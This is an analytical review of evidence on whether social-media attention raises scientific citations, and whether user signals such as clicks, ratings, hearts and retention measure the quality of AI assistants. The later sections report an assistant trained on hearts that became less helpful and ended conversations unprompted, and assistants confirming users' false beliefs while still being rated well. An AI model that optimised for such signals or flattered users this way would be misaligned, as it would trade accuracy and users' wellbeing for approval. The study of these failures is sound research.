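Branch, Côté and nine other scientists ran the trial reported in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024). They had an average of about 15,000 Twitter followers each at the start. Each scientist took one journal in ecology, marine science or a related field. Once a month for ten months, the coordinator drew five recent papers at random from each journal, and the scientist tweeted about one in their usual style and left the other four as controls. This gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

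In the five journals that supplied download data, readers downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the next day. After three years, the tweeted papers had about twice as many tweets as the controls (24.0 against 11.7). They averaged 8.6 citations against 8.0 in Web of Science, and 13.4 against 12.0 in Google Scholar, but chance could easily produce either difference.

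Two further trials found no gain. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, a report on the #TweetTheJournal study, followed 162 articles for about a year. The median article in each group had one citation, and the tweeted articles had no more Mendeley readers than the others. *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) has the longest follow-up, at 4.5 years. It covers 177 articles from the neurosurgery journal *Acta Neurochirurgica*, half of which the journal's publisher had tweeted once in 2020. The tweeted articles averaged 12.8 citations and the controls 16.5.

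The table adds two trials that Branch and colleagues describe, one in public health and one in headache medicine.

| Field | Articles | Promotion | Follow-up | Citations of promoted articles | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 2 years | 4.11, against 3.65 | No |
| Thoracic surgery | 112 | One tweet, 11 retweets | 1 year | 3.1 gained, against 0.7 | Reported yes, reanalysis no |
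| Cardiology | 694 | One tweet, 24 hours' free access | About 2 years | 12% more | Reported yes, reanalysis no |
| Headache medicine | 48 | Press releases, graphics, many platforms | 2 years | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database | In two databases of three |
| Ecology and related fields | 550 | One tweet by a scientist with many followers | 3 years | 7% or 12% more, depending on the database | No |
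| Neurosurgery | 177 | One tweet by the publisher | 4.5 years | 22% fewer | No |

### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement is probably due to chance. The Scholarly Kitchen's *fill in the blank leads to more citations* (2022) gives Davis's estimate that a trial would need 6,693 articles for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one citation. The cardiology trial had about a tenth as many articles and a 15% chance. A trial that small usually reaches significance only when chance exaggerates the effect, which may be why the first cardiology report found an effect of 43%.

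Chance can also make tweeting appear to reduce citations. After one year, the tweeted neurosurgery articles had 31% fewer citations than the controls (p = 0.044). That is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but it is hard to see how a tweet could discourage researchers from citing a paper.

Branch and colleagues acknowledged that if the true gain matched the one they observed, they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect it in Google Scholar and 770 in Web of Science. These figures are optimistic because they are the sizes at which the observed gain would just reach significance. A trial that large would miss a true gain of that size about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take more than twice as many papers.

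The cardiology and neurosurgery results can be combined because both include estimates from a negative binomial model. Weighting each by its precision gives an average gain of about 4%, with a 95% interval from −11% to 20%. The two results differ enough that this average is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the 35% citation gap between tweeted and untweeted gastroenterology articles came from the editors' choices.

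Length of follow-up explains little. The shortfall for tweeted neurosurgery articles shrank slowly, from 31% at one year to 25% at two and 22% at 4.5, with no sign of a late gain. The choice of papers may matter more. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the cardiology team randomized only articles it had already selected because they seemed relevant to cardiologists. The comparison is still fair, but it applies only to papers of that kind. Schmidt and colleagues also suggest that the 24 hours of free access might have helped, but this seems unlikely to matter much, since longer free access made no difference in Davis's earlier trial.

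Field and intensity are harder to assess because the trials differed in both field and type of promotion. The headache campaign was the most intensive and has some of the better evidence for a gain, but it promoted only 24 papers. The public health journal posted about each article three times and found no effect, although it started with only 403 Twitter followers.

### From a tweet to a visit

A tweet can bring a citation only if someone who sees it opens the paper. Few people did in Branch and colleagues' trial, where the average tweet appeared on screens 2,973 times and led to 18 clicks on the link. In the neurosurgery trial, there is no sign that the tweets brought any readers. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* (Vieli, Battilana and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one year the average tweeted article had 587 page visits and 183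 PDF downloads, compared with 591 and 188 for the average control.

This step is easier to see at the journal *PeerJ*, which lists the websites that sent visitors to each article. *Tracing Digital Footprints to Academic Articles* (2016) used these records for 1,432 papers and found that at least 57% of visits came from outside the journal's own site. General search engines sent the most visitors, followed by social networks, then news sites and blogs.

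Wang, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Social media attention increases article visits*, followed 110 *PeerJ* articles for 345 days. The number of tweets about an article correlated at 0.87 with its number of visitors from Twitter. The median article had six tweets and 11.5 such visitors, and 72% of all visits from Twitter came in the first week. Referral records are good evidence that tweets led to visits, but they can't show whether the visitors would have found the paper anyway. The Scholarly Kitchen (2019) describes an earlier trial in which tweets from editors' personal accounts brought a radiology journal more page visits in the first week, while tweets from the journal's own account did not.

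The link between attention and citations gets weaker with each step. In the PLOS articles that Wang and colleagues had analysed in 2014, the Altmetric Attention Score correlated at 0.35 to 0.40 with views of the web page, at 0.23 to 0.30 with PDF downloads, and at 0.14 to 0.22 with citations. They proposed that attention leads to views and that some views lead to citations. If attention were linked to citations only through downloads, the correlation between score and citations should roughly equal the product of the other two correlations. It does:

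| Year of publication | Score with PDF downloads | PDF downloads with citations | Product | Score with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 2010 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2011 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 2012 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

This fits two explanations equally well. Publicity may bring downloads, which then bring citations, or researchers' interest in a paper may produce its downloads, its citations and some of its publicity.

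### When researchers see the paper

The evidence that attention causes citations is stronger when the attention comes from people who write papers. In 1991 the sociologist David Phillips and colleagues compared *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the *New York Times* had covered in 1979 with others from the same issues and categories. A press release that year from UCSD, Phillips's university, reported that the covered articles received 73% more citations in the first year and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication.

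To test whether journalists at the *Times* had simply picked the best papers, Phillips used a strike at the newspaper from August to November 1978. The journalists still selected medical articles for a reduced edition, but the newspaper printed it only for the record and did not sell it, and the public never saw their choices. These articles had no citation advantage, so Phillips concluded that publicity had produced the advantage in 1979.

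The comparison cleanly separates the effect of publicity from the effect of selection, but it uses few articles. Three months of a weekly journal is about 13 issues, and the newspaper covered only some of the articles in each. A sample that small could miss a moderate selection effect, so the press release's word "disproves" is too strong.

A much larger natural experiment comes from arXiv, which sends physicists a list of new papers in their field each weekday, roughly in order of submission. From 2002 to 2004, the astrophysics list averaged about 30 papers, and only the top two fit on a screen. A paper keeps its position for one day, and arXiv's search pages don't show that position afterwards. Yet *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009) found that astrophysics papers at the top of the list later had a median citation count 83% higher than papers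 lower down.

Papers submitted just after the 16:00 deadline appear first on the next day's list, and many authors aim for the top. Submissions in the ten minutes after the deadline were at least five times as frequent as at any time outside the first half hour. Authors seem to do this with their better papers. Astrophysics papers from those ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers submitted more than half an hour after the deadline.

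Some papers reached the top by accident, for example on days when few authors had hurried to submit. Haque and Ginsparg used these papers to separate the effect of visibility from that of authors' self-selection.

| Field | Citation advantage at the top of the list | Advantage for papers there by accident | Extra early downloads for papers there by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 53% |
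| High-energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 46% |

A day of visibility therefore seems to have raised citations years later, by an amount similar to the increase in early downloads. Only 147 astrophysics papers reached the top by accident in three years, too few to show a reliable difference from the fifth position. Papers that landed in the top three positions by accident had a combined median of 12 citations, against 9 for those in positions 10 to 40, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Last but not Least*, Haque and Ginsparg (2010) found a boost of nearly the same size for papers near the end of the list in two areas of theoretical high-energy physics, which makes sense if some readers start from the bottom.

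These results make it hard to accept Branch and colleagues' suggestion that the scientific literature is resilient to attention gaming on social media. Eighteen clicks are too few to test that, and many of them probably came from people who will never write a paper. The arXiv list, by contrast, reached a whole research community when its members were looking for something to read.

Kudlow and colleagues tested paid promotion to a similar audience. They randomly chose half of 3,200 articles from 64 journals and promoted them for six months through TrendMD, which shows links to related papers beside journal articles. After three years, the promoted articles averaged 48.1 citations and the controls 37.5, a 28% difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. This is by far the largest trial, and its result is consistent with the arXiv results.

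The gain is suspiciously large, though. The study paid for 96,000 clicks, or 60 per promoted article, so a gain of 10.5 citations means one extra citation for every six clicks, which would be remarkable even if early citations led to more. The promoted articles also had more citations before the promotion began, averaging 1.04 each against 0.86 for the controls. In health and medical sciences, one of the areas with the largest gains at 12 months, the averages were 3.1 and 1.9. Articles that start ahead tend to stay ahead, so some of the 28% gain may come from chance differences between the groups. One of the three authors was also affiliated with TrendMD, and an independent replication would be more useful than a longer follow-up.

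### Does attention track quality?

If one tweet adds few citations or none, the correlation between tweets and citations must come mostly from something that attracts both tweets and citations. Branch and colleagues think this is the value of the paper, an explanation they call "good papers are good", and Schmidt and colleagues lean the same way. Their trials do not show this, because a null result is just as compatible with tweeters and citers both following famous authors.

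The best direct test uses the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise in which UK experts score universities' research for originality, significance and rigour. *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023) compared the 2021 scores of more than 67,000 journal articles with their altmetrics in 34 subject areas. The number of Mendeley readers was the best altmetric in most areas, and its correlation with the experts' scores exceeded 0.5 in three. The correlation for tweets was above 0.3 in eight areas. Altmetrics correlated most strongly with the scores in the health and physical sciences and most weakly in the arts and humanities.

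A correlation of 0.3 means that, of two papers picked at random, the one with more tweets has the higher expert score about 60% of the time. That is modest, but citations don't predict expert scores much better. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, a companion study of 87,739 articles, found correlations between citations and expert scores of 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the field. Where tweets do best, they predict expert scores about as well as citations do in a middling field.

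These scores are not fully independent of popularity, because some panels could consult citation counts and any assessor could recognise a famous author or a prestigious journal. But universities submitted only work they thought was strong, which narrows the range of quality and probably lowers the correlations.

Citations seem to track quality less well when quality means that a finding is true. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) uses data from three large projects that repeated published studies in psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers whose results failed to replicate had on average about 153 more citations than papers whose results held up. The gap remained after the failed replications were published, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia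 and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and that interesting results get cited more.

The three projects covered fewer than 150 studies in total, and citation counts are so skewed that a few famous papers can greatly change an average. A broader study did not find the same pattern. *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers over the past two decades* (Youyou, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each of 14,126 papers was to replicate. Citations were unrelated to the estimates, but papers with more media attention had lower estimated chances of replicating. The study is limited by its reliance on predictions, since nobody has tried to replicate most of the papers. Neither study gives any reason to treat a high citation count as a sign that a psychology finding is true.

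A paper can score well with experts and still fail to replicate. Surprising results score well for originality and significance, but they are also more likely to be wrong than expected ones. Attention could therefore correlate positively with expert scores and negatively with reliability in the same set of papers.

Retracted papers show a similar pattern. In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) matched 3,851 retracted papers with unretracted papers from the same journals that had similar publication years, numbers of authors and author reputations. The retracted papers had received more attention after publication, both in news outlets and on social media. By the time they were retracted, interest in their findings had mostly run out, and the discussion was about the retractions.

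Attention may also cause retractions, since errors are more likely to be caught in a paper with thousands of readers. The comparison therefore can't show that widely discussed papers contain more errors. Peng and colleagues also found that tweets about the retracted papers were more critical than tweets about the others. A tweet count combines warnings and recommendations, so it loses some of the information about quality in the tweets' text.

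### The "other kinds of impact" defence

Supporters of altmetrics reply that all these tests use the wrong standard, because the counts were meant to capture kinds of influence that citations miss. Stefanie Haustein, who found little connection between tweets and citations in biomedicine, made this point in The Scientist's *Tweet Talk*. "People don't tweet for the scientific content, but because it's interesting," she said, adding that the most popular articles had health implications or were funny or surprising. Branch and colleagues see public knowledge of science as a benefit whether or not it leads to citations.

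This is a reasonable defence of tweeting about research, and the jump in downloads in their trial supports it. It is a weaker defence of the counts, because if the aim is to inform the public, someone still has to check that papers with higher counts inform more people. In the neurosurgery trial, the tweeted articles had an average Attention Score of 5.2 after 4.5 years, about three times the controls' 1.7. Schmidt and colleagues took this as a sign of broader reach, but the tweeted articles had slightly fewer page visits than the controls (1,448 against 1,503). Some people may have learned something from the tweet without opening the paper, but neither the score nor the visit count measures how many did.

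## Do clicks, dwell time and thumbs-up predict satisfaction and continued use?

On the evidence so far, clicks, dwell time and thumbs-up predict satisfaction and continued use only weakly. Simple rules based on clicks or dwell time correlate at about 0.2 to 0.3 with how satisfied people say they are with an AI answer. The best published method, which combines behaviour with the text of the answer, reaches 0.46. Users who give thumbs-up or hearts are more likely to keep using an assistant, but very few users give either. When Meta trained an assistant to get more hearts, it became more cheerful and less helpful, and began saying goodbye to users who weren't ending the conversation.

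### Clicks on AI answers

A traditional results page was mostly a list of links, so a person who clicked nothing had often failed to find what they wanted. A complete AI answer needs no click. When someone leaves without clicking because the page already answered their question, search researchers call it "good abandonment", and it looks the same in a log as giving up.

The lower click rate on pages with AI Overviews doesn't even show how much the Overviews reduced clicking, because they appear more often for some kinds of search than others. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which uses the same browsing records as Chapekis and colleagues, found an AI summary on 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of searches of ten words or more, and 60% of searches that began with a question word. A short factual question may need no click even without a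 summary, while someone who types the name of a website usually wants to go there.

A/B tests avoid this problem. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) uses 12 of them to compare a measure of predicted good abandonment with sessions per user, which indicates whether people come back. In one experiment with a new ranking model, clicks rose but predicted good abandonment fell. In another, a click-based measure got worse while predicted good abandonment improved, and longer-run engagement did not contradict the improvement. The company uses the new measure alongside its older ones because agreement between it and sessions per user does not prove that either captures satisfaction.

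### Dwell time on AI answers

A long stay may mean careful reading, confusion or a long-winded answer. Wang and colleagues, in their November 2026 study of AI Overviews, describe a user who searched for "Conference poster layout", kept the Overview in view for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The user ticked "Too Verbose" as a reason for dissatisfaction but not "Not What I Wanted", and the second search seems to build on the layout that the Overview had recommended. This suggests that the long view was a bad sign and the reworded query a good one, the reverse of their usual interpretation in web search.

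The study compared dozens of ways to predict satisfaction, using two datasets. The larger contains 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of an unnamed company's search engine, who rated the Overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up questionnaire. The smaller contains 554 searches by 31 people in a laboratory, who rated the Overview after every query. The table shows how well each type of method's predictions correlated with the ratings. The search engine figures come from 1,318 searches set aside for testing.

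| Method | Search engine | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on clicks and reworded queries | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Rule based on dwell time | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Best method using only the query and the Overview's text | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Best older model of user behaviour | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| New method (STaRS) | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Both simple rules did worse than a language model that was given the Overview but no data on what the user did. The older behaviour models did better than the rules, but their inputs also included a quality score for the Overview's text, so their results don't come from behaviour alone.

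STaRS gives a language model the query, the Overview, the user's actions and the text of any pages the user saw or clicked. The model notes what each action suggests about satisfaction, marks it as positive, negative or neutral, and then predicts the rating. For the search-engine data, Wang and colleagues also trained the model on 5,271 rated searches, rewarding it for accurate predictions and for interpreting the most informative actions correctly.

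Adding the user's actions to an untrained version of the method raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.35 to 0.41 on the search-engine data, so the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for rose from 12% to 17%. In the laboratory data, that share doubled from 8% to 16%. Behaviour is therefore useful when a model can interpret it in context, but most of the variation in ratings remains unexplained. Even the fully trained method missed the user's rating by an average of 1.1 points on the five-point scale.

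Satisfaction is also a limited measure of quality, because a signal could predict it perfectly and still be a poor guide to factual accuracy. Automated scores for whether an Overview was faithful to its sources correlated at only 0.03 to 0.08 with the search-engine users' ratings, while scores for relevance to the query correlated at 0.23 to 0.32. The faithfulness correlations could be low because the automated scores are imperfect, or because nearly all the Overviews were faithful, which would leave little variation to detect. But we would also expect this result if people can judge relevance at a glance and rarely check sources.

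Dwell time can still rise along with better outcomes. In *SkillChain*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used automated reviews of answers from an Alibaba shopping assistant, which answers questions about photos, to improve its instructions. The changes raised the average review score from 65 to 72 out of 100. In a one-week A/B test with about 80,000 daily users in the test group, average dwell time rose by 2.85 seconds and the share of users who came back within seven days rose by 1.61 percentage points.

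The share of responses that people read to the end also rose, by 4.98 points, so people probably spent the extra time reading rather than puzzling over the answer. Combining signals makes each easier to interpret. But this was one change to one product, and a different change, such as padding every answer with an extra paragraph, could raise dwell time without making people more likely to return.

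### Follow-up messages

In a chat, the user's next message often contains a reaction to the last response. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) tested whether the tone of that message could substitute for a rating. The study sampled 372 Google developers who had each made more than ten requests to a coding assistant in the company's internal editor, and who sent about 36,000 messages over nine weeks. A language model scored the tone of every message that followed a response, and classified about 7% of all messages as negative and 1% as positive. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns.

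The automated labels matched those of human readers 75% of the time. Tone only weakly predicted continued use. Developers whose messages had been more positive over four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant at all in the next four, but the correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned. The study included only developers who had made more than ten requests, which may have weakened the link by leaving out people who tried the assistant a few times and gave up.

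Nam and colleagues also found that conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. Measuring engagement by messages per conversation would therefore have scored the negative conversations highest on average.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a follow-up that isn't clearly praise or complaint. *WildReward* (2026), a method for training reward models on real conversations, treats a relevant follow-up question as a sign of interest. It also reclassifies some ambiguous messages as positive if they resemble a nearby message that contains praise, which enlarged its set of positive examples by 29%. Liu and colleagues count a request for information missing from the response as negative. Both readings are sensible, but a user who asks "And what about children under five?" could be pleased with the answer, annoyed by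 the gap, or both.

Classifying these messages automatically is hard too. When Liu and colleagues used a small language model to sort every follow-up in 108 conversations into praise, complaint or neither, its labels matched the human labels only 55% of the time. Human readers agreed with one another much more often, so the main limitation was the model, and current models would probably do better. Messages that the user never meant as feedback would still be ambiguous.

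*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 conversations with Tencent's assistant Yuanbao for signs of dissatisfaction, which gives a sense of how common each reaction is.

| Sign of dissatisfaction | Times found |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the request | 4,773 |
| Replying too soon to have read the response | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the response | 187 |
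| Clicking "dislike" | 65 |

Their rule for identifying replies sent too soon improves on a fixed cut-off, such as the 30 seconds used in web search, because it accounts for the length of the response. It flags a reply that arrives within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the response, so the limit for a 100-character response is 15 seconds.

Repeats and rephrasings outnumbered dislikes by more than 200 to 1. Some of these repeated requests may have been harmless, since a person who enjoyed one bedtime story may ask for another in almost the same words. Hong and colleagues had a language model check the cases that their rules picked out, but it also had to infer what the user had in mind. They point out that sharing is also ambiguous, because people share responses both to recommend them and to complain about them.

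### Who leaves a rating, and on what

Rating a response interrupts the user and brings them almost no benefit, so most people never do it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation systems, cites earlier findings that explicit feedback overrepresents expressive people, and that users give it more readily on media and entertainment than on complex tasks. If the same is true of assistants, a thumbs-up rate mostly reflects casual requests from expressive users, and is much less informative about less expressive users with complex requests, such as a long tax question.

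In the interface tests described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons to report unhelpful or irrelevant responses. When the problem seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful response, or looked like a technical fault, some skipped the buttons and looked for another way to report it. A count of thumbs-down could therefore miss some of the failures that matter most.

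Users can also penalize a model for responding correctly. *WildReward* found that users often react negatively when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise tended to be slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they found users praising models for complying with requests that the models should have refused. In one of the two datasets, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety rules.

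Written comments have a different bias. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared the tone of users' comments with their overall satisfaction scores in two product surveys. Positive comments usually came from satisfied users, but so did many of the negative ones. People who like a product still report what annoys them, hoping someone will fix it, so a high share of negative comments is poor evidence of a bad product.

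More data does not remove these biases. Suppose version A of an assistant satisfies 80% of its users and version B satisfies 70%, but B is chattier, so 0.8% of its satisfied users leave a thumbs-up, compared with 0.5% of A's. With 100,000 users each, A gets 400 thumbs-up and B gets 560. An A/B test would correctly show that B gets 40% more, and the developer would launch B even though it satisfies fewer users.

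When few conversations have ratings, models can be used to predict the missing ones. Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models whether users had liked or disliked each of 2,000 responses. Half had been liked, so guessing would get 50% right. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 75%, but it recognised only 62% of the disliked responses, and all 26 models predicted likes too often. Telling models to infer what kind of person the user was before judging the response raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points, so a rating depends partly on who gives it.

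Hong and colleagues then trained a model on about 17,000 real ratings. It reached 77% accuracy, flagging 72% of the disliked responses but also 18% of the liked ones. Bad responses are less common in ordinary traffic than in the test, so a larger share of its flags there would be wrong. If one response in 20 deserved a dislike, more than four in five flags would be false alarms. The model is therefore better suited to comparing the average responses of two assistants than to finding individual failures. Even then, it predicts only the ratings of people who choose to rate, and nobody knows whether users who don't rate would agree.

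### Hearts and retention at Meta AI

Han and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that ratings are associated with continued use. They found that users who gave hearts were more likely to stay with Meta AI, using a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with each factor. They controlled for several other differences, including how many prompts a user sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

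Users who gave thumbs-up were also more likely to stay, though the link was weaker than for hearts, and users who gave thumbs-down were less likely to stay. The controls matter because heavy users have more chances both to leave a heart and to return. But the controls can't remove every such difference, since someone fond of chatbots may give hearts and come back whatever the assistant writes.

Hearts are also too rare to identify most of the people who will stay. At one heart per 1,000 messages, a user who receives ten responses has about a 1% chance of having given any. Suppose half of all new users stay, including everyone who gave a heart. The correlation between giving a heart and staying would still be only about 0.10, because hearts can't distinguish among the other 99% of users. As with blog mentions of papers, the lack of a heart is almost no evidence of whether a user will stay.

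In the same study, predicted and observed rates of hearts had a much higher correlation, 0.95, but this result does not involve retention. Han and colleagues used their heart-predicting reward model to score ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in its rate of hearts when real users tried it in an A/B test.

With only ten versions, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the reward model clearly predicted hearts well. This doesn't show that it could predict whether users would stay, and Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention "can be much more difficult to model effectively". Users give a heart to a single response, but their decision to come back may depend on dozens of responses and on much else in their lives.

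The regression also compares users, so it doesn't show how changing the responses through training would affect retention. Training for hearts would improve retention only if a response that attracts more hearts also gives people more reason to return.

### Why the assistant learned to say goodbye

Han and colleagues trained all three versions of the assistant from Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models. For each prompt, the model generated four responses, and training favoured the one that a reward model scored highest. There were separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

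| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts is small in absolute terms, at 128 per 100,000 responses instead of 100. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

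Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The differences in score are more meaningful. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of responses, using a formula in which a gap of *d* points means that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). If the published scores are on that scale, annotators would prefer the original version to the weight-0.3 version about 56% of the time, and to the weight-0.1 version about 52% of the time. The loss is close to negligible at the lower weight and noticeable but not dramatic at the higher one.

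The goodbyes came from users' habit of closing a pleasant conversation with a heart. The assistant is likely to be saying goodbye at that point, and responses with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. A good conversation led to both the heart and the goodbye, but the reward model learned only that the two occurred together. It therefore gave higher scores to responses containing a goodbye, and training made those responses more common.

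The resulting assistant sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and the response with the higher heart score began "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." In another, a user typed gibberish, and the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

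Goodbyes were the most visible sign of the problem, but they can't explain most of the extra hearts. Natural goodbyes attracted hearts at twice the average rate. If the added ones did too, an increase in goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would raise total hearts by only about 2%, far less than the actual 28%. The main cause was probably tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

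Users value friendliness, and it may be much of what they wanted from those conversations. But the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so training on it rewarded accuracy only weakly. The reward model also scored some appropriate refusals too low. Han and colleagues had little success filtering such cases out of the training data and relied on the separate safety model to compensate.

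Han and colleagues report the A/B test's results for hearts but not for retention, which they list as a signal to explore in future work. The published results therefore don't show whether retention rose with the increase in hearts. An assistant that is nicer to talk to might bring people back, but one that asks fewer questions and ends conversations early might give them less reason to return.

### What two-week retention can show

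Unlike ratings, retention can be measured for every user, including those who never rate an answer. An A/B test that measures retention can show that a change to an assistant made more people return, as one did for Alibaba's shopping assistant. But detecting small effects takes many users. With 80,000 users in each group and about 30% of them returning, a test will usually detect only differences of about 0.6 percentage points or more. Many worthwhile improvements, such as fixing an error that affects one answer in 500, would have a much smaller effect.

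People also return for reasons other than quality. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 users of AI assistants, recruited mainly from technology forums. ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come from a competitor. Because both groups rated the same product, Awan and colleagues attribute the gap to habit and a tendency to stay with the default. Part of the gap may arise because people who started with ChatGPT, disliked it and stopped using it more than six months earlier would not have rated it.

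Lock-in is harder to judge. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82% used two or more assistants, and Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible. That may be true of enthusiasts, but it is less likely to be true of annual subscribers or employees whose company provides only one assistant. The Google developers in Nam and colleagues' study used a tool built into their employer's editor, so some may have kept using it just because it was there.

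People who use several assistants can move most of their work elsewhere and still count as retained. Han and colleagues count a user as retained if they are active at any point between days 8 and 14, so someone who asks one trivial question on day 9 counts the same as someone who relies on the assistant every day. Counting active days would distinguish these two users, although frequent use is not always good for the user.

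Many consequences also take longer than two weeks to appear. For example, a developer whose program breaks in its second month still counts as a success at day 14.

Dissatisfied users also skew the data when they leave. Hong and colleagues looked at 2,000 complaints to Yuanbao and found that more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint. Those users may have come back another day, but the ones who didn't left no further ratings, so later averages exclude them.

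Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant and half are satisfied. If 80% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones return, the returning group has 400 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied users. Satisfaction appears to have risen from 50% to 80%, although nobody changed their mind. If an update then makes the product worse for the dissatisfied users, so that only 10% of them return, satisfaction among those who remain rises to 89%.

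Developers can avoid this error by comparing everyone assigned to each version, including those who left. In the example, measured retention would then correctly fall from 500 users to 450. It still would not separate people the assistant failed from people who no longer needed it. Developers can find that out only by asking the people who left, who are probably even less likely to answer a survey than the users who stayed.

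## Do users' ratings show whether advice and emotional support did them good?

Ratings of advice and emotional support mostly reflect how a conversation felt and are poor evidence that it helped the user. In experiments, people rate flattering advice more highly than critical or neutral advice, even though the flattery makes them less willing to make up after a quarrel and may leave them slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Users of Claude who regretted acting on its advice tended to rate it badly, but those who had come to believe something false continued to rate it well. Randomized studies lasting two to four weeks have found no lasting gain in wellbeing from talking to an assistant. Users of the mental health chatbot Ash reported feeling better after four weeks, but that study had no control group.

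### Ratings of risky conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

A small model first discarded conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's own account of the research and cover about 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025.

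| What is at risk | Moderate | Severe | How often severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude endorses a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user hands over moral judgment altogether | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

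Sharma and colleagues applied the same scales to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it does not arise just because people discussing relationships rate more generously than people fixing code.

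They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have judged or acted against their own values, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. In the December conversations, for example, some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But when users had adopted false beliefs, the share of thumbs-up stayed above average. Some people in those conversations had become convinced of elaborate conspiracies, and had ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result.

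### Regret and false belief

The result for false beliefs matters most to anyone using ratings to measure quality. A developer can account for regret, at least in principle, by asking for the rating a month later, when the user knows how the message was received. Waiting does not help with a false belief, because a user who still holds it still thinks the assistant was right and would give the same good rating. If they kept using the assistant, they would also count as retained. Someone has to check the belief against the facts to discover the problem.

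This result probably rests on a small fraction of the half a million rated conversations. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs of an action that went against the user's values. At those rates, 500,000 conversations would include about 240 with signs of a false belief and 90 with signs of such an action, although rated conversations may include more of both.

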